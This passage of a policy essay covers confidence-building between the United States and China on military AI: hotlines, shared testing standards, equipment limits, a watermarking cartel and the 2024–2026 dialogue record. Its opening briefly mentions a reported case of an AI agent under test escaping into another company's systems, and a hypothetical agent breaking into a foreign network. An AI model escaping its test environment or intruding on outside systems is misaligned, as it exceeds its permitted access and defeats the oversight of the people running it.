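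An AI hotline would have the same limit. Suppose an American AI agent breaks into a Chinese network during a test. An article from Tsinghua University mentions a similar reported case, in which an OpenAI agent under test escaped into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. American officials could call to say that the break-in was an accident and explain how they were stopping it, but Chinese officials would have to decide whether to believe them. A caller who wanted cover for an attack would say much the same thing. Miles Brundage, writing in Kreps and colleagues, also warns that a hotline may be too slow if automated systems on both sides are already responding to each other.

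With shared testing standards, a state would know how carefully its rival checks military AI before using it. CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021), a report from a Washington think tank, suggests that armed forces publish their testing procedures but not the results. This might calm a government that fears its rival is rushing untested software into service, and so reduce the pressure to do the same. The drawback is that a rival that learns to test properly will have more reliable weapons. For example, a rival that measures and then reduces the false-alarm rate of its submarine detection becomes more dangerous to a state worried about its submarines.

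Civilian companies' testing practices could make such standards easier to write. Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, observes that these practices are already partly public, so diplomats can refer to them without exposing a secret programme. It also argues that armed forces adopt AI slowly enough for an agreement made now to stay relevant for years. This is more plausible for submarine detection, which needs new equipment, than for hacking.

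An agreement on autonomous incidents would set rules for how uncrewed ships, aircraft and submarines behave near a rival's forces. Such rules are useful because outsiders can watch what a drone does, even though they cannot read its code. A country could promise, for example, that its drones will fire only if fired on first, or that they will stay out of certain areas.

This would work better on the surface than underwater, where a submarine crew may not notice a drone following them and so cannot report a violation. The United States and China signed similar agreements on maritime safety in 1998 and on air and sea encounters in 2014, but CNAS notes that dangerous incidents continued. In 2020 Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in the Chinese military, nonetheless called for measures with the United States that would cover military AI, citing the 1972 agreement as an example.

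Military officers from the two sides could also ask each other directly about systems that worry them. Private talks put less pressure on both sides to look strong than public statements do. But these talks are hardest to arrange when the two sides trust each other least.

### Limits on things that rivals can see

A state may gain more by limiting the equipment a rival needs to use a detection model than by trying to limit the model itself. Suppose the rival has only enough aircraft and attack submarines near the patrol areas to attack two of the state's four missile submarines at once. Even with a perfect model, two would still be able to retaliate, so the state could stop worrying about whether the model's success rate was 90% or 99%.

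Coe and Vaynman's reasoning supports this approach. They note that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a complete ban, because one hidden weapon changes the balance less. Similarly, a few patrol aircraft over a limit would matter less than a secret detection model under a total ban, and they would be easier to spot. The naval treaties between the world wars needed no inspectors for the same reason, and they worked for more than a decade.

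Such limits would have substantial drawbacks. Patrol aircraft and attack submarines also protect merchant ships and hunt ordinary enemy submarines, so a navy that limited them would give up more than a means of disarming its rival. Small seabed sensors are harder to count than aircraft. The United States, China and Russia would each want to know how the other two countries' forces affected the bargain. For hacking, there may be nothing suitable to limit.

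### Unilateral restraint

A state can act without waiting for an agreement. In the earlier example, the rival's suspicion fell from 5% to about 1% when the state did not build new submarines. Karl Mueller, another contributor to Kreps and colleagues, expects real reassurance to be slower, because foreign observers can nearly always find some action or remark that fits what they already suspect. They also give actions more weight than words, so a country that published principles for responsible military AI and then ignored them could lose credibility.

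Mueller suggests a less demanding step: the leader in a race could stop exaggerating what its technology can do. This would barely affect a government's security, but AI companies' claims get much more attention, and the need to attract investors gives those companies a reason to exaggerate. Mueller also favours protective steps that pose little threat to anyone, such as making data centres harder to disable and getting better at identifying who carried out an attack. Decoys for a navy also pose little threat, and they reduce the harm a rival's capability could do, though they leave that capability as uncertain as before.

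A state would send a much stronger signal by deliberately making itself vulnerable. Mueller doubts this would be easy for the United States, whose AI industry is large, spread out and mostly private. Doing so would also conflict with efforts to protect that industry from attack.

### A cartel to mark military AI

In their 2025 chapter in Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe propose a way to reduce the need for inspections, because inspecting AI would reveal so much about everything else that uses it. A cartel of leading states and companies would make military AI look different from civilian AI. Members might put digital watermarks in military systems, run them on special chips or separate networks, and require them to record their reasoning in a form that people can check. They would audit one another and deny advanced military AI to countries that refused to follow the rules.

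Companies might join for commercial reasons. American chemical firms accepted the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because they could have lost about $600 million a year if member countries had shut them out of regulated markets. Timber companies seek certification because some buyers pay more for certified wood. Governments buy a lot of AI and could offer similar rewards.

The proposal would help most with ordinary dual-use products. If a drone for surveying farms and a drone for finding targets had visibly different hardware, a neighbour would have less reason to fear the first. The proposal would help much less with a model that finds submarines, whose purpose is already clear to anyone who knows about it. A watermark would confirm that the model was military but wouldn't show how well it worked. A state that wanted to hide the model would also leave the watermark out.

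Vaynman and Volpe accept that the cartel could survive only if no state could gain an overwhelming advantage by reaching advanced AI first, or a large and lasting one by disguising military technology as civilian. The rules would also have to avoid exposing company secrets that would weaken a member's wider position. The first two conditions mean that the cartel would be least reliable where a government most feared a decisive capability.

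American policy has also moved away from separating military and commercial models. Hegseth's 30-day deadline for adopting new commercial models would leave little time to build military versions. Vaynman and Volpe assumed that companies would keep publicising their breakthroughs, but by late 2026 American companies had models far stronger than the ones they sold.

### What the United States and China have agreed

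The two governments have talked about AI several times, but have put little in writing.

| Date | Content | Form |
|---|---|---|
| **November 2024** | Humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | White House written account of a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi |
| **September 2026** | A "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange by November, and a channel for reporting incidents | White House fact sheet |
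| **September 2026** | The two countries can continue to discuss AI and prevent its misuse, and AI must stay under human control | Chinese government's written account |
| **November 2026** | Humans should take part in all military decisions made with AI | Remarks by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent |

The US-China talks on AI go back to a meeting between the two presidents in San Francisco in November 2023, according to Fudan University in Shanghai. The first round took place in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls it a mismatch because Washington sent technical experts while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests that Beijing saw the talks partly as a way to steady the whole relationship, while Washington saw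 them as a specialised channel for managing risk.

The nuclear statement of November 2024 is the most specific of the four items in the table, but it is still a sentence in an account of a meeting, with no procedure for checking it. Perry World House wrote in 2026 that governments had not yet formally committed not to let AI decide on a nuclear launch.

Before Xi visited Washington in September 2026, Reuters reported plans for the first official talks devoted only to AI since Trump returned to office, and said Bessent would lead the American side (Chen, 2026, *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*). In New York, Bessent's team proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. The White House then announced that both sides had agreed to a communication channel. According to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026), Beijing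 did not immediately comment.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that they agreed on minimum guardrails for AI, and that the United States tightened its limits on chip exports to China just before the meeting. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) described a difference between the two leaders that talk of guardrails might hide.

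The next day, Bessent told the television channel CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should be involved in military AI decisions (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He added that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (Faisal, *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*, 2026). More than a week later, Udinmwen noted that neither side had explained how the agreement would work (*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

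Human control might prevent a war that began with a software error, but even a detailed treaty on it would do little to reassure a navy worried about its submarines. An admiral could look at a map produced by a detection model and personally order a disarming strike on every submarine it showed.

The dialogue could become more useful if each government assigned it to agencies whose staff can test models and act on what they learn. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that without such agencies the leaders' support will produce "a channel rather than a process". The article from Tsinghua University criticizes China for not publicly setting out a clear agenda, which has left the United States to propose much of it. It also warns that competition may overshadow the talks unless both governments bring their policies closer to their stated aims.

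### Would faster and more visible progress be safer?

Sarah Kreps, in the opening essay of Kreps and colleagues, argues that the most dangerous period is the long wait for artificial general intelligence, when governments know that something powerful is coming but cannot tell how close their rivals are. If progress were faster, and rivals could follow it through published tests and estimates of computing power, they would spend less time guessing. Kreps also hopes that general AI could help leaders predict how others will interpret a blockade or a new weapon. Rival governments could run simulations on their own systems but agree on common assumptions and formats to make their forecasts easier to compare.

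This argument depends more on how visible progress is than on how fast it is. Kreps assumes that governments will be able to see test scores, the scale of training and other signs of progress, and admits that a state that opens up while its rival stays secret may be worse off. If companies keep their best models internal, faster progress could make foreign estimates go out of date sooner. Faster progress could also improve submarine detection several times during the decades that one class of submarine is in service. In some formal models of races, each side becomes more reckless when it sees a rival close behind.

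Brundage thinks that speed itself is the danger and that competition already leads companies to cut corners. Companies once held some new models back for many months, but by 2025 outside testers often had only days or weeks to examine a model before its release. If armed forces behave the same way, they may put systems into service before they understand them. Cold War rivals had years to work out ideas about deterrence and set up ways to talk, while AI can change a military balance in weeks or months.

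Brundage's remedy is a set of common safety standards, with audits to check compliance and rewards for countries that take part. One of the standards would protect the most capable models from theft. Washington and Beijing might both want this because a stolen hacking model could reach terrorists or smaller states. Similarly, each would generally prefer the other's nuclear weapons to be secure. Kreps and Brundage both want more openness about what AI systems can do. They disagree about whether a faster race would produce it, and Brundage's examples of shrinking test periods suggest it would not.

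Drexler, by contrast, expects deep uncertainty to last and sees some benefit in it. Nobody can be confident of winning an AI race, because surprising methods keep appearing, spies may already have stolen the leader's secrets, and weapons often perform unexpectedly in war. A cautious leader should therefore prefer an arrangement that is safe whoever turns out to be ahead. Drexler thinks certainty could be more dangerous. A nuclear-armed state that was sure it was losing might, for example, explode a weapon high above its rival to destroy the electronics in the rival's data centres.

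Daley similarly concludes that two countries may both accept monitoring while neither knows whether a lead would last, but that a country sure of a lasting lead has little reason to warn its rival. Uncertainty about who will win can thus make negotiation easier.

But uncertainty about what a rival already has also drives worst-case inference, and a state cannot see the doubts that might hold its rival back. Drexler proposes "structured transparency", in which a state proves that a weapon has certain limits without showing how it works. The missile sensor of the 1980s did this for one kind of weapon. A state could similarly let a rival confirm that an underwater drone's battery is too small for it to follow a submarine across an ocean. That would be easier than proving how well the drone's software detects submarines by sound.
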